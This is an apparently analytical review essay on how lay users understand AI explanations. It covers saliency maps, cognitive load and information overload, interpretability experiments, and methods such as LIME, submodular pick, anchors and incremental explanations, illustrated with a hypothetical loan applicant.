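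Users of the full system also did better on the answerable questions, so the chatbot's repeated reminders of what an explanation can't show don't seem to have taught them to choose "cannot tell" every time. Their accuracy on answerable questions about contributions was 80.4%, compared with 67.6% for people who had no chatbot, and the gain for curves was similar.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The chatbot groups had instructions to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and some suggested questions closely resembled those on the test. These groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for everyone else. The test came straight afterwards, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The paper's overall scores for two groups are four to five points higher than their separate scores imply, but this difference is too small to affect the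 main result.

More seriously, no group received additional explanations without also hearing about the limits, so the claim that more explanations are not enough still depends on the nine interviews. The full system may have done better than the limits-only chatbot because its users saw more kinds of explanation, and they may not have needed to be told what was wrong with their first reading.

Among people who saw the same chart of contributions, those who heard only about the limits from the chatbot rated the chart as less detailed than those who had no chatbot. The full system removed this disadvantage.

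### Highlighted pixels and words

A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a model's output, and users can easily mistake these regions for the whole cause. In an early test, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in a photograph. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones along with the network's results. Those who also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a barely significant difference.

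The maps had a bigger effect on what people thought the network was using. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. A map can't highlight the lighting or contrast of a whole photograph, even if these caused the error. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues didn't establish which features the network relied on, so the maps may have made people's ideas more or less accurate.

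A highlighted region also doesn't show what the network detected there. In one map, the red area covered the track beneath a train. The network may have learned to recognise rails, or it may have responded to any pair of long parallel lines.

People misread highlighted words in similar ways. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, coloured the words of reviews at random, with redder words supposedly more important to an AI. They asked 50 people how important particular words had been to it. Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but people also rated longer words as more important, up to a length of about eight letters, probably because longer words made larger blocks of colour. Replacing the coloured text with bar charts removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency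 Explanations* (2023) found that word length also affected ratings when the colours showed computed importance scores for Wikipedia texts.

Some people relied on their own opinion over the explanation. One rated the importance of a red full stop only 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. People also rated words with strongly positive or negative meanings as more important than their colour indicated, but only in one of the three experiments.

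### Explaining a machine like a person

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand an AI's behaviour with the concepts they use for human behaviour. To explain what a person did, we usually say what they believed, what led to the belief, and what would have happened otherwise. We also mention outside causes that had nothing to do with the belief.

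In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Dirt on the camera makes the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it drives too fast, and then a hidden bump throws it off the road. The dirt and the sign explain what the car "believed". The bump is an outside cause, because the car would have misread the sign even without the bump. The contrasting case is a car with a clean camera, which would have driven at 20 km/h.

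Jacovi and colleagues point out that common explanation methods leave out at least one of these parts, and argue that readers fill the gap with their own assumptions. Suppose a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". The highlighting doesn't show whether the model treated the word as a nationality or a kind of food, or which replacement would have changed the rating. Similarly, the coloured bands in Baer and colleagues' experiment showed which part of a curve mattered but not how.

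This argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. The interviews about Alex support the part about filling gaps, but they don't clearly support the part about human behaviour. Taking a steep curve as a sign of importance is a mistake in reading charts, which people can make without imagining that the model has beliefs.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend giving readers all the missing parts and letting them test their ideas on the model. They count an explanation as successful if the reader's picture of the model doesn't conflict with what the reader later observes. This standard is lenient. Dana's brother, who thinks the bank refuses renters, could watch many more decisions before seeing one about a renter with a spotless record, which could contradict his belief.

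### The reader or the explanation?

If the main problem is how people reason, they need to be taught to read explanations, and adding information won't help much. There is some evidence for this. *CoAX* (2026) reports interviews with 20 students, some of whom looked for patterns in the importance scores alone and ignored the values behind them. For example, a reader might notice that income mattered a lot to Dana's score without checking whether her income was high or low. The interviewees who used the dashboard to confirm a mistake also had the information they needed.

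Tešić and Hahn found that a short note about what an explanation leaves out can help. In their experiments, an AI predicted that a friend called Tom earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, they were more willing to recommend such steps as a way to earn more, although they did not think the factors predicted salary any better. In a second experiment, with 271 people, some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes a higher salary. With the note, people who read the counterfactuals were no more willing to recommend the steps than people who saw only the prediction.

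The note added a limit on what the explanation shows, and it worked without any training in causal reasoning. This suggests that omissions cause a good part of the over-reading. Participants in both studies led by Xuan had a short description of what each explanation showed, and most still read too much into it. People seem to need to be told what an explanation *doesn't* show, at least for the conclusion they are about to draw.

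Nobody can list every such conclusion in a letter, and a long list would be hard to use. Explanation Navigator avoids this by waiting for the user's question. A bank that sends letters has to guess the question, but that isn't difficult in Dana's case. Under her list of contributions, the bank could write that the numbers don't show what would raise her score, and then add the counterfactual about making one late payment instead of three. She might conclude from the counterfactual that late payments counted most against her, which is true in her case, although the counterfactual doesn't show it.

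## When does an explanation contain too much information?

Extra information can make people worse at predicting what a model will do and at noticing its mistakes. The experiments in which lay users did worse did not measure mental effort, so they don't establish that information overload was the cause, though researchers often blame it. In experiments that measured effort, explanations either made the task easier or made no clear difference.

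### What would count as overload

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of about seven items. How much fits into one item depends on what a person already knows. The nine letters CIAFBINSA become three items for someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Similarly, "debt-to-income ratio" is one item for a loan officer and several for Dana, so a letter that is easy for the officer may be too much for Dana.

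Cognitive load theory divides mental effort into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, and extraneous load comes from its presentation. Germane load is the effort of understanding the material, which a good explanation should cause. A reader who finds an explanation hard work is therefore not necessarily overloaded.

Information overload is the point at which further information makes understanding or decisions worse. To show it, researchers need to find that performance falls as they add information, and that load accounts for the fall. Let $I$ be the amount of information in an explanation, $L$ the reader's load and $P$ her score on a test. A simple model is

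$$L = l_0 + aI, \qquad P = p_0 + bL + cI.$$

One more unit of information changes the score by $ab + c$, where $ab$ is the effect of the resulting change in load and $c$ is the information's effect through everything else, such as the reader learning something useful.

Suppose a second page in Dana's letter raises her effort by 2 points on a seven-point scale, and each point of effort lowers her test score by 4 percentage points. If the page's content adds 3 percentage points, the net effect is 2 × (−4) + 3 = −5, which is overload. If the content adds 12, the net effect is a gain of 4 percentage points for the same effort. So a high effort rating doesn't by itself show overload. Neither does a lower score, because the content's effect, $c$, can be negative, for instance if the second page misleads her.

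Straight lines like these can't show where adding information stops helping and starts doing harm, so an experiment needs at least three amounts of information to find that point. A link between effort and mistakes also doesn't show that the explanation caused either, because people who find a subject hard tend to report more effort and make more mistakes whatever the explanation contains. It is safer to change the load directly, as Gaviria and Corredor did when they made students hold dot patterns in memory.

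### Ratings, seconds and second tasks

Researchers usually measure load by asking people to rate it. Some ask a single question about mental effort, while others use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks the task went. Researchers can combine the six answers into one overall score, but this can hide a change in mental demand because the score includes physical demand, which an explanation on a screen doesn't affect. People also give their ratings after the task, when feeling that they failed may make it seem harder than it was.

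Researchers can measure response time without a questionnaire, but the result is ambiguous. A slow reader may be struggling or interested, and a fast reader may have understood immediately or given up.

A third method gives people a second task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If the main task uses up most of their attention, they press the key more slowly. This method doesn't rely on people judging their own effort, but the second task can interfere with the main one. Researchers can also track eye activity.

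Few studies have tested how explanations of AI affect cognitive load. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, searched five databases and found 17 relevant publications, of which only five had tested this effect. The other 12 discussed it theoretically.

### Two visible features, then eight

The best evidence that more information can hurt comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood, most of them with a model's help. One version of the model used only two features of a flat:

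$$\text{price} = \text{constant} + \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet}.$$

The other version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Every participant saw all eight facts about each flat and the model's prediction, and some also saw how much each feature added to or subtracted from that prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one flat, so almost the only difference between the groups was how much of the model they saw.

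The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on 10 flats, then saw 12 more. For each new flat, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output much better than anyone else. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst on average, even worse than people who saw no workings. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. Anyone with a calculator could have used the eight-feature formula to predict the model's output almost exactly, so the participants had the information they needed but couldn't use it.

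The same kind of display helped with two features and apparently hurt with eight, which looks very much like overload. But the test by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues doesn't establish that eight visible features are worse than eight hidden ones. They made the comparison only after seeing the data, and they compared the eight-feature group with the other three groups combined, one of which had done unusually well. They also didn't measure load.

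One number in the eight-feature formula may also have confused people, even those with attention to spare. The model subtracted money for each additional room because the number of rooms overlaps with the number of bedrooms, but a buyer would expect more rooms to raise the price.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last flats in each test were unusual, and the model overpriced them. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this figure stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't, even though seeing it should have helped them spot the mistake.

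The researchers had made up this flat, so it had no true price. The other odd flat was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that flat, people who saw the model's workings gave estimates further from the true price than people who didn't, and everyone with a model did worse than people without one. The loss in accuracy appeared again in the second experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers overwhelmed people, who then failed to notice how strange the flat was. They tested this in a fourth experiment, in which 800 people used the two-feature model and half saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't, as before. With it, the two groups' estimates no longer differed significantly, and for one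 of the two odd flats they were practically identical.

The message worked even though it added text to the screen, so its success doesn't show that people had too much information. The display that caused the trouble contained only a constant and two amounts. The number of features also seemed to make little difference to whether people caught the mistakes, which is why the fourth experiment used only the shorter model. If quantity were the problem, people should have done clearly worse with eight visible features than with two.

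Distraction explains these results better. Seeing the model's workings drew people's attention away from the flat until the message brought it back. The third experiment also fits this explanation, since about 1,000 people priced every flat before they had heard of any model. Having already looked at each flat carefully, they corrected the model's mistakes equally well whether or not they later saw its workings. Colouring the relevant path in Kleinberg and Marsh's large causal diagrams helped in much the same way.

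Another possibility is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, people wrote down their guess of the model's prediction just before giving their own price. Those who knew the formula would have written down a high number for the flat with three bathrooms. Anchoring can't be the full explanation, because the loss remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess.

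### Slower, but no less accurate

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. They invented aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw rules that a system supposedly used to recommend meals or medicines for an alien. For example, a rule might recommend vegetables or dairy for a certain mood and certain weather.

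The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times a condition appeared in them and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions used as a unit in the rules. For example, the rules might first define "gloomy" as rainy and grumpy, then use "gloomy" in later lines. The table shows how many extra seconds people who answered correctly took with each addition.

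| Addition to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more appearance of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts slowed people down in both versions. Length had a clear effect only in the medicine version, and the effect of repetition could have been due to chance. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier report on this research, also found that people responded more slowly to more complex rules, but extra lines seemed to slow them down the most. So new concepts may not always slow people down more than length does.

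Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. A name shortens the later lines, but readers have to go back to its definition. Dana would likewise have to remember what "financial strain" combines to follow the rest of her mechanistic explanation. On these figures, an explanation with five such names might take her half a minute longer, and hers would combine less familiar things than rain and bad moods.

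None of the additions significantly reduced accuracy, so by the definition of overload, nobody in this experiment was overloaded. People handled the extra demand by taking more time. They had been told to put accuracy before speed, and the rules stayed on the screen for as long as they needed them. A loan applicant who won't spend another 20 seconds on a letter might well make more mistakes.

The sample also makes overload harder to detect. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed too many practice questions. Some of those excluded were surely rushing to get paid, but others may have found the rules too much to handle, and a study of overload most needs to include them.

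The type of question mattered as well. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed input would alter the result than to make a recommendation from the rules, and they were right less often. An explanation that is manageable for one purpose can therefore be too demanding for another.

### Simple against complete

In *Explanations that backfire* (Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado, 2022), 573 people each judged one of two AIs, which either decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. Each person received either no explanation or one that was opaque, simple or detailed. Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Simple explanations had stronger effects on both than detailed ones did.

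Ferguson and colleagues discuss this result in terms of information overload. However, only their abstract appears in the conference proceedings, and in it they describe understanding as perceived and mention neither a test of understanding nor a measure of load. Some readers of a detailed explanation may have realised how complicated the decision was, much as Zemla and Corral's students realised how complicated a device was when they saw its parts. Those readers' lower ratings would then be more accurate rather than a symptom of overload.

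Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found nearly the opposite. They gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and had them rank six written explanations of it. The "complete" explanation described all the causes of the decision. Most of the others compared the person's case with something else and mentioned only the differences that mattered.

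Overall, people preferred the complete explanation and ranked it highest for being sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy. But they ranked it lower than most of the others for how easily they could tell important information from unimportant. Participants evidently noticed this extra effort and thought it worthwhile. One said the detail helped to "form a big picture" of the decision.

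The refused loan was the exception. People were less keen on the complete explanation there, and most often preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with somebody who had been approved. Both indicate how an applicant might get the loan. So Dana might prefer a short explanation because it is more useful to her, even if a complete one wouldn't overload her.

The amount of information can't explain all of these rankings. Another explanation was just as thorough but compared the person with others who had received the same decision, and participants ranked it second to last for trustworthiness and usefulness. Some said they disliked comparisons of any kind, and only the complete explanation had none. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured opinions and didn't test understanding. Their complete explanations were also short, so they may not have come close to overloading anyone.

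In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied people's mental models instead of their preferences. According to Lage and colleagues, the study varied the explanations of a recommendation system and found that completeness (telling the whole truth), as distinct from soundness (telling nothing but the truth), was important for building an accurate mental model. Herm cites the same study as early evidence that explaining more can reduce load. An incomplete explanation can also be tiring, because the reader has to guess what is missing.

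The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of how completeness helps than of how much it helps. It is still a serious objection to any rule that shorter explanations are better. A complete explanation of a simple system may fit on half a page, and a long explanation of a complicated one may still leave out the part that matters.

### When an explanation makes the task easier

Herm compared the mental effort that different explanations require. Most of the 246 medical students in the analysis had little or no experience with AI. The students judged whether chest X-rays showed Covid-19, with the help of a neural network that was right about 96% of the time. Each student saw one X-ray with no explanation and one with each of five kinds of explanation, then rated the effort from 1 to 7.

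| Explanation | Median effort | Correct (%) | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49 | 73 |
| How the whole model works | 5 | 55 | 52 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65 | 50 |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68 | 60 |
| Why the model did not choose the other answer | 3 | 81 | 39 |
| Highlighted area that mattered | 2 | 87 | 35 |

Students who received no explanation reported the most effort and performed worst. If load simply rose with the amount of information, they should have reported the least effort. An explanation adds reading, but it can also remove other work, in this case searching an X-ray for signs of disease.

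Of the five explanations, the one covering the whole model took about as much effort as any and helped least. Herm suggests that an explanation with so much information could overwhelm people who are not AI experts. But accuracy didn't fall below the level with no explanation, so this isn't overload in the strict sense. The explanations also differed in kind, not just in amount, and knowing how a network handles X-rays in general may not help much with a particular X-ray.

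Herm reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between effort and accuracy. That figure seems to be based on average accuracy at each of the seven effort levels, which makes the correlation look much stronger than it would be for individual answers. It also doesn't show what causes what, since a student who has no idea what to look for will find the task hard and will probably get it wrong.

Some explanations may also have revealed the network's answer more clearly than others. Students without an explanation did no better than chance, so they apparently couldn't see that answer. If a highlighted area made it obvious, students could copy it with little thought, and the model's accuracy would account for theirs. This would be a sensible way to read an X-ray with help, but it wouldn't show that the students understood the model.

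*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) also found that an explanation can reduce effort. Its 213 participants tried to soft-boil eggs in an imaginary machine by adjusting settings such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude. An AI recommended settings using Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by trying some and learning from the results. The recommendations were slightly off, and participants had five attempts to correct them.

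Participants first cooked three eggs with only the recommendations, then three more with both the recommendations and an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. All three formats showed which settings were worth changing, and the rules and text also gave a range to try for each setting.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs cooked perfectly (%) | 29 | 54 |
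| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 49.3 | 41.6 |

The overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly, but the scores for mental demand and effort fell significantly. The three formats worked about equally well.

Everyone got the eggs with explanations second, so some of the improvement probably came from practice, and there is no way to tell how much. But practice is unlikely to account for all of it, because the explanation narrowed the search so much. For an ostrich egg, the starting temperature could be anywhere from 0 to 35 degrees, and the explanation told people to try between 32 and 34.

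This information helps because it works as an instruction, and every line leaves people with less to do. A feature attribution for Dana's loan gives her no such instruction, so Chakraborty and colleagues' result doesn't show that she would find it undemanding. Participants said they understood the egg machine better with explanations, but nobody tested whether they could predict what it would do with a new egg. Lower mental demand doesn't show that they could, since PatchLens also felt less demanding than Transformer Explainer without improving quiz scores.

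### Counting the information instead

If an explanation's load depends on the quantity of information, it might be possible to calculate that load from what is on the screen. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tried this in *Engaging with AI* with 108 people who chose between pairs of meals for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose alone, saw an AI's choice, then received one of six aids and could change their choice.

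The researchers calculate load from the logarithm of the number of elements a reader has to process. A four-bar chart of past results has a load of $\log_{10} 4 \approx 0.60$. Written explanations had a load of 1.52, and labelled pictures of the meals had a load of 1.75. Three questions from the AI, meant to make people think again, had the highest load, at 1.97.

Chen, Luo and Sra's results don't support their conclusion that people do best with a balanced load, because no cut-off in load separates the aids that significantly raised accuracy from those that didn't. Accuracy rose significantly when people saw how confident the AI was and how likely they themselves were to be right, an aid with a load of 0.60. The chart of past results had the same load, but its effect wasn't significant. Having people enter their own confidence levels, with a load of 1.20, didn't raise accuracy significantly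 either. Yet accuracy did rise with either the written explanations or the labelled pictures (the paper contradicts itself about which), and both had higher loads than that.

Another possible reason the confidence figures helped is that the language model estimating each participant's chance of being right had access to the correct answer. A low figure could therefore hint that a participant's first choice was wrong without explaining why.

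A calculated load also ignores differences between readers. The same four bars that are trivial for someone who reads charts every day may baffle someone who doesn't. Chen, Luo and Sra asked people directly about mental demand, but averaged the answers with ratings of how consistent the AI seemed. The groups did not differ significantly on this average, which is hard to interpret. With 18 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small or moderate difference.

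The AI's questions are the most likely case of overload in this study, and the paper describes them that way. But people who received them did neither measurably better nor measurably worse. All six aids came after participants had answered twice, and one person who had to enter confidence levels said the decision was already made by the third phase.

### Other reasons why less can be better

There are at least four possible reasons why people do worse, or trust an AI less, when they are given more information. Different remedies would work for different reasons, so researchers can tell them apart by testing which remedy helps.

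| Reason | What should help |
|---|---|
| Overload | More time, or the same content in smaller portions |
| Distraction | Pointing out the relevant part and leaving the rest in place |
| Low motivation | A reward for correct answers |
| Detail that reveals a flaw | Nothing, if the AI really is flawed |

The evidence is strongest for distraction, because researchers have tested a remedy for it, both with the unusual flats and with causal diagrams. Distraction partly overlaps with overload, since a person with enough spare attention could look at both the formula and the flat. But distraction can occur even when there is little on the screen, as with the two boxes that Kleinberg and Marsh added to their small diagrams.

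Low motivation alone probably doesn't explain why participants in the first price experiment seem to have predicted the model worse when they could see its formula. They received $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to work through eight multiplications for each flat. But if they had ignored the formula, they should have done about as well as people who couldn't see it. At least some of them probably tried to use it and made mistakes. They may still have tried less hard than somebody buying a flat would, and none of the four experiments offered a bonus that could have tested this.

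The last possibility is that more detail gives people more chances to notice that an AI is wrong, in which case they should trust it less. This is the biggest problem for anyone who treats trust as a measure of success. In the meal experiment, some of the AI's questions mentioned pizza when there was none on the plate, and one participant said that the mistake "made me want to pick the other one instead". A researcher who looked only at trust ratings might have concluded that the questions had overloaded people.

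It is less clear whether something similar happened to Ferguson and colleagues' participants. If the detailed explanations had mentioned a factor that people thought no AI should use to judge patients or offenders, people should also have rated the AI as less fair. The level of detail had no effect on fairness ratings, which counts against this kind of flaw, but the detail might still have made the AI seem less competent.

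Added information can also change decisions by affecting trust, even when it is easy to process. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 health professionals diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that first gave only a diagnosis, then added probabilities, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally the areas where it was more or less sure. Some of these features raised stress, but the professionals' diagnoses became less accurate when the AI showed high confidence, because they relied on it too much. A percentage is quick to read, so overload is unlikely to explain those mistakes. The participants were experts, mostly radiologists, and lay users would have even less knowledge to check a confident number against.

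## Can people learn how a model behaves without being overloaded?

People need to see many varied cases to learn how a model behaves, and every explained case gives them more to read. Researchers have tried to address this by choosing the cases carefully, stating where each explanation applies, teaching in stages, simplifying charts and having a language model write the explanation. Only two of these approaches come with a test of forward simulation, and both gave partial gains. Studies of the others mostly measured reading time, memory or satisfaction.

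### How quickly the reading adds up

Chromik and colleagues' table listed seven features for each of 16 loans, for a total of 112 values. Each value also had a contribution, which added another 112 numbers. Even with this much information, the table could easily miss the combinations of feature values that matter.

To see how two yes-or-no features interact, a reader needs all four combinations of their values, as with past defaults and self-employment in the invented model that scored Ann and Beth. Seven features form 21 pairs, which makes 84 combinations.

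If all seven features are yes-or-no, a bank could show all 84 combinations of feature pairs with six well-chosen applicants, because each applicant shows one combination for every pair. But so many features would change from one applicant to the next that a reader could hardly tell which pair had made the difference. For a fair comparison, the other five features have to stay the same. That takes 29 applicants, or 203 values: one starting applicant, seven with one feature changed, and 21 with two features changed. These show how pairs interact only around that one starting applicant. Covering every possible combination of the seven features would take 2⁷ = 128 applicants and 896 values.

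Most features of a real model probably don't interact this much, so a reader could skip many of these cases, but she doesn't know which ones.

### Choosing a few cases

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The paper also proposes submodular pick, a method for choosing which explanations to show based on how many a person is willing to read.

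Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of case $i$. For text, the importance of a feature across all the explanations is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once. The algorithm starts with the explanation that has the highest value, then repeatedly adds whichever one contributes the most new importance. Finding the best set would take too long, but this method always achieves at least 63% of that set's value.

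In an invented example with four loan explanations, every weight is 1. Late payments appear in three explanations, so their importance is √3, or about 1.73.

| Applicant | Features in the explanation | Value if chosen first | Value added after Amir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | late payments, income, loan amount | 4.56 | – |
| Bea | late payments, income | 3.15 | 0 |
| Carl | late payments, loan amount | 3.15 | 0 |
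| Dee | time in job, self-employment | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a budget of two explanations, the algorithm picks Amir's and Dee's. The reader sees every feature without having to read Bea's and Carl's explanations, which repeat features from Amir's.

Counting features this way ignores interactions, though. Ann's and Beth's explanations contained the same two entries, with contributions of the same size but opposite signs, +10 for Ann and −10 for Beth. The formula drops the signs, so once it has picked Ann's explanation, Beth's adds nothing. The reader would see only one of the two and learn a false rule about past defaults that the other could have corrected.

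*ExplainReduce* (2025) uses a more suitable measure. It counts a case as covered when at least one explanation predicts the model's output for that case within a fixed margin of error, and it looks for a small set of explanations that covers as many cases as possible. Ann's formula would not cover Beth if it got her score wrong. The method searches in much the same greedy way, with the same 63% guarantee.

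The test of submodular pick with real people measured whether they could choose the better of two models, not whether they could predict a model's behavior. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared two models that sorted texts as being about Christianity or atheism. One relied partly on irrelevant words from email headers and scored 94.0% on the original data but 57.3% on new websites. The other, a cleaned-up version, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Each worker saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per document, and 100 workers tried each setting. With LIME explanations of randomly chosen documents, 75% picked the better model, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and more did so when submodular pick had chosen the documents.

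The workers could do this because they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. In Chen and colleagues' terms, they used knowledge of the task to find the model's errors. Nobody asked them to predict how either model would sort a seventh document.

People can learn how a model behaves from a few explained cases when it follows one simple rule. In another experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?*, a deliberately bad model labeled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky otherwise. Twelve of 27 graduate students mentioned snow after seeing ten predictions, and 25 did after seeing the same ten with explanations. Lay users might do worse, because the students had all taken a machine learning course and had already seen the pictures once when they got the explanations. Ten pictures would hardly be enough for anyone to learn a model with 21 possible interactions.

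### Rules that state where they apply

A LIME explanation doesn't show which other cases it fits. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed replacing the formula with an IF-THEN rule that shows which cases it covers. In such a rule, called an anchor, the conditions almost guarantee the model's output, whatever the other features are. For a model that judged loans on several features, one anchor was that if the applicant's FICO score (an American credit score) is 649 or less, the loan is bad.

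Each rule has two measures. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the explained case and $z$ an altered version of it, then

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ applies to } z\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(A \text{ applies to } z\big).$$

Suppose an anchor for Dana's loan is "three or more late payments and an income under £25,000, so refuse". If the rule applies to 200 of 1,000 altered applications and the model refuses 192 of those, coverage is 0.20 and precision is 0.96. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time, keeping several promising candidates. It returns the candidate with the highest coverage among those that reach a precision of 0.95.

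Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors by forward simulation. Participants predicted the output of a model that judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and they could answer "I don't know". The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, so they weren't lay users. The figures in the two middle columns are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the study's averages.

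| Explanations seen | Attempted (%) | Correct, of all cases (%) | Wrong, of all cases (%) | Correct, of those attempted (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 44 | 36 | 54.8 | 29.8 |
| One LIME formula | 89.2 | 61 | 28 | 68.3 | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 43.1 | 43 | 0 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| Two LIME formulas | 78.5 | 71 | 8 | 89.9 | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 62.3 | 54 | 8 | 87.4 | 10.5 |

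Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors let people predict a model more precisely and with less effort. The claim about effort is well supported, since predictions took much less time. The gain in precision came mainly from people knowing when not to answer. With a single anchor, people got no more cases right than with no explanation, but they gave no wrong answers. After two explanations, people made more correct predictions with the formulas than with the anchors, and about as many wrong ones.

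Anchors did better on a second model, which predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. After two explanations, with anchors, people attempted 45.4% of cases and got 95.8% of those right; with formulas, they attempted 63.1% and got 72.9% of those right. Which explanation is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction would do. Someone deciding whether to apply for a loan might well prefer making no prediction to being confidently wrong, because she risks a fee and a mark on her credit record.

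Most people also preferred anchors (21 of 26), and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with formulas but did better with anchors.

An anchor explains only the cases that meet its conditions. Dana's rule doesn't cover an applicant with two late payments, and a reader might wrongly infer that the model would approve her. Several anchors together cover more cases but can still leave many unexplained. In a simulation with the re-arrest model, one randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, and ten chosen by submodular pick covered about half.

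Rules also get longer near the model's threshold, where almost any change alters the outcome. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for his prediction needed nine conditions, including his country, race, marital status and occupation. The longest and narrowest rules would therefore go to borderline applicants, who would have the most reason to ask what a small change could do for them.

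### One formula, then the exceptions

Physics students learn Newton's laws first and relativity later, as a correction for very high speeds. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) applied this idea to explaining a model that estimated house prices in King County, Washington. The explanation used the same basic formula for all houses and added corrections for large ones.

For houses under 2,500 square feet, each additional 1,000 square feet added $95,000 to the estimate. For larger houses, the reader added a correction of $120,000 to that rate, making it $215,000. The fitting algorithm penalized every correction, so it kept as many as possible at zero. With four features and a constant, one formula with two corrections contains seven numbers, compared with ten for two separate formulas.

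Bo and colleagues compared this design with three others. The gap in the table is the average difference between the explanation's estimate and the model's prediction.

| Explanation | How it works | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One formula for all houses | $68,400 |
| Incremental | One formula plus corrections for large houses | $53,800 |
| Subglobal | Separate formulas for small and large houses | $48,500 |
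| Local | A new LIME formula for each house | $32,400 |

The incremental explanation therefore gave up about $5,000 of accuracy, compared with two separate formulas, in exchange for fewer numbers to remember.

In the main experiment, 160 people on Prolific each used one kind of explanation. For each of 30 houses, they predicted the model's price without the explanation, predicted it again with the explanation, and then saw the real answer. When they couldn't see the explanation, people who had learned the global formula were wrong by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 across the other three groups. The local group did worse than the incremental and subglobal groups on large houses, as one would expect if people can't apply one house's formula to another.

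This improves forward simulation, but only over a formula that fits badly. The incremental group predicted no better than the group with two separate formulas. Knowing that large houses follow different rules seems to have helped, rather than learning those rules as corrections. The corrections did save time, since people with the incremental or global explanation took about 47 seconds per prediction and the others took about 56.

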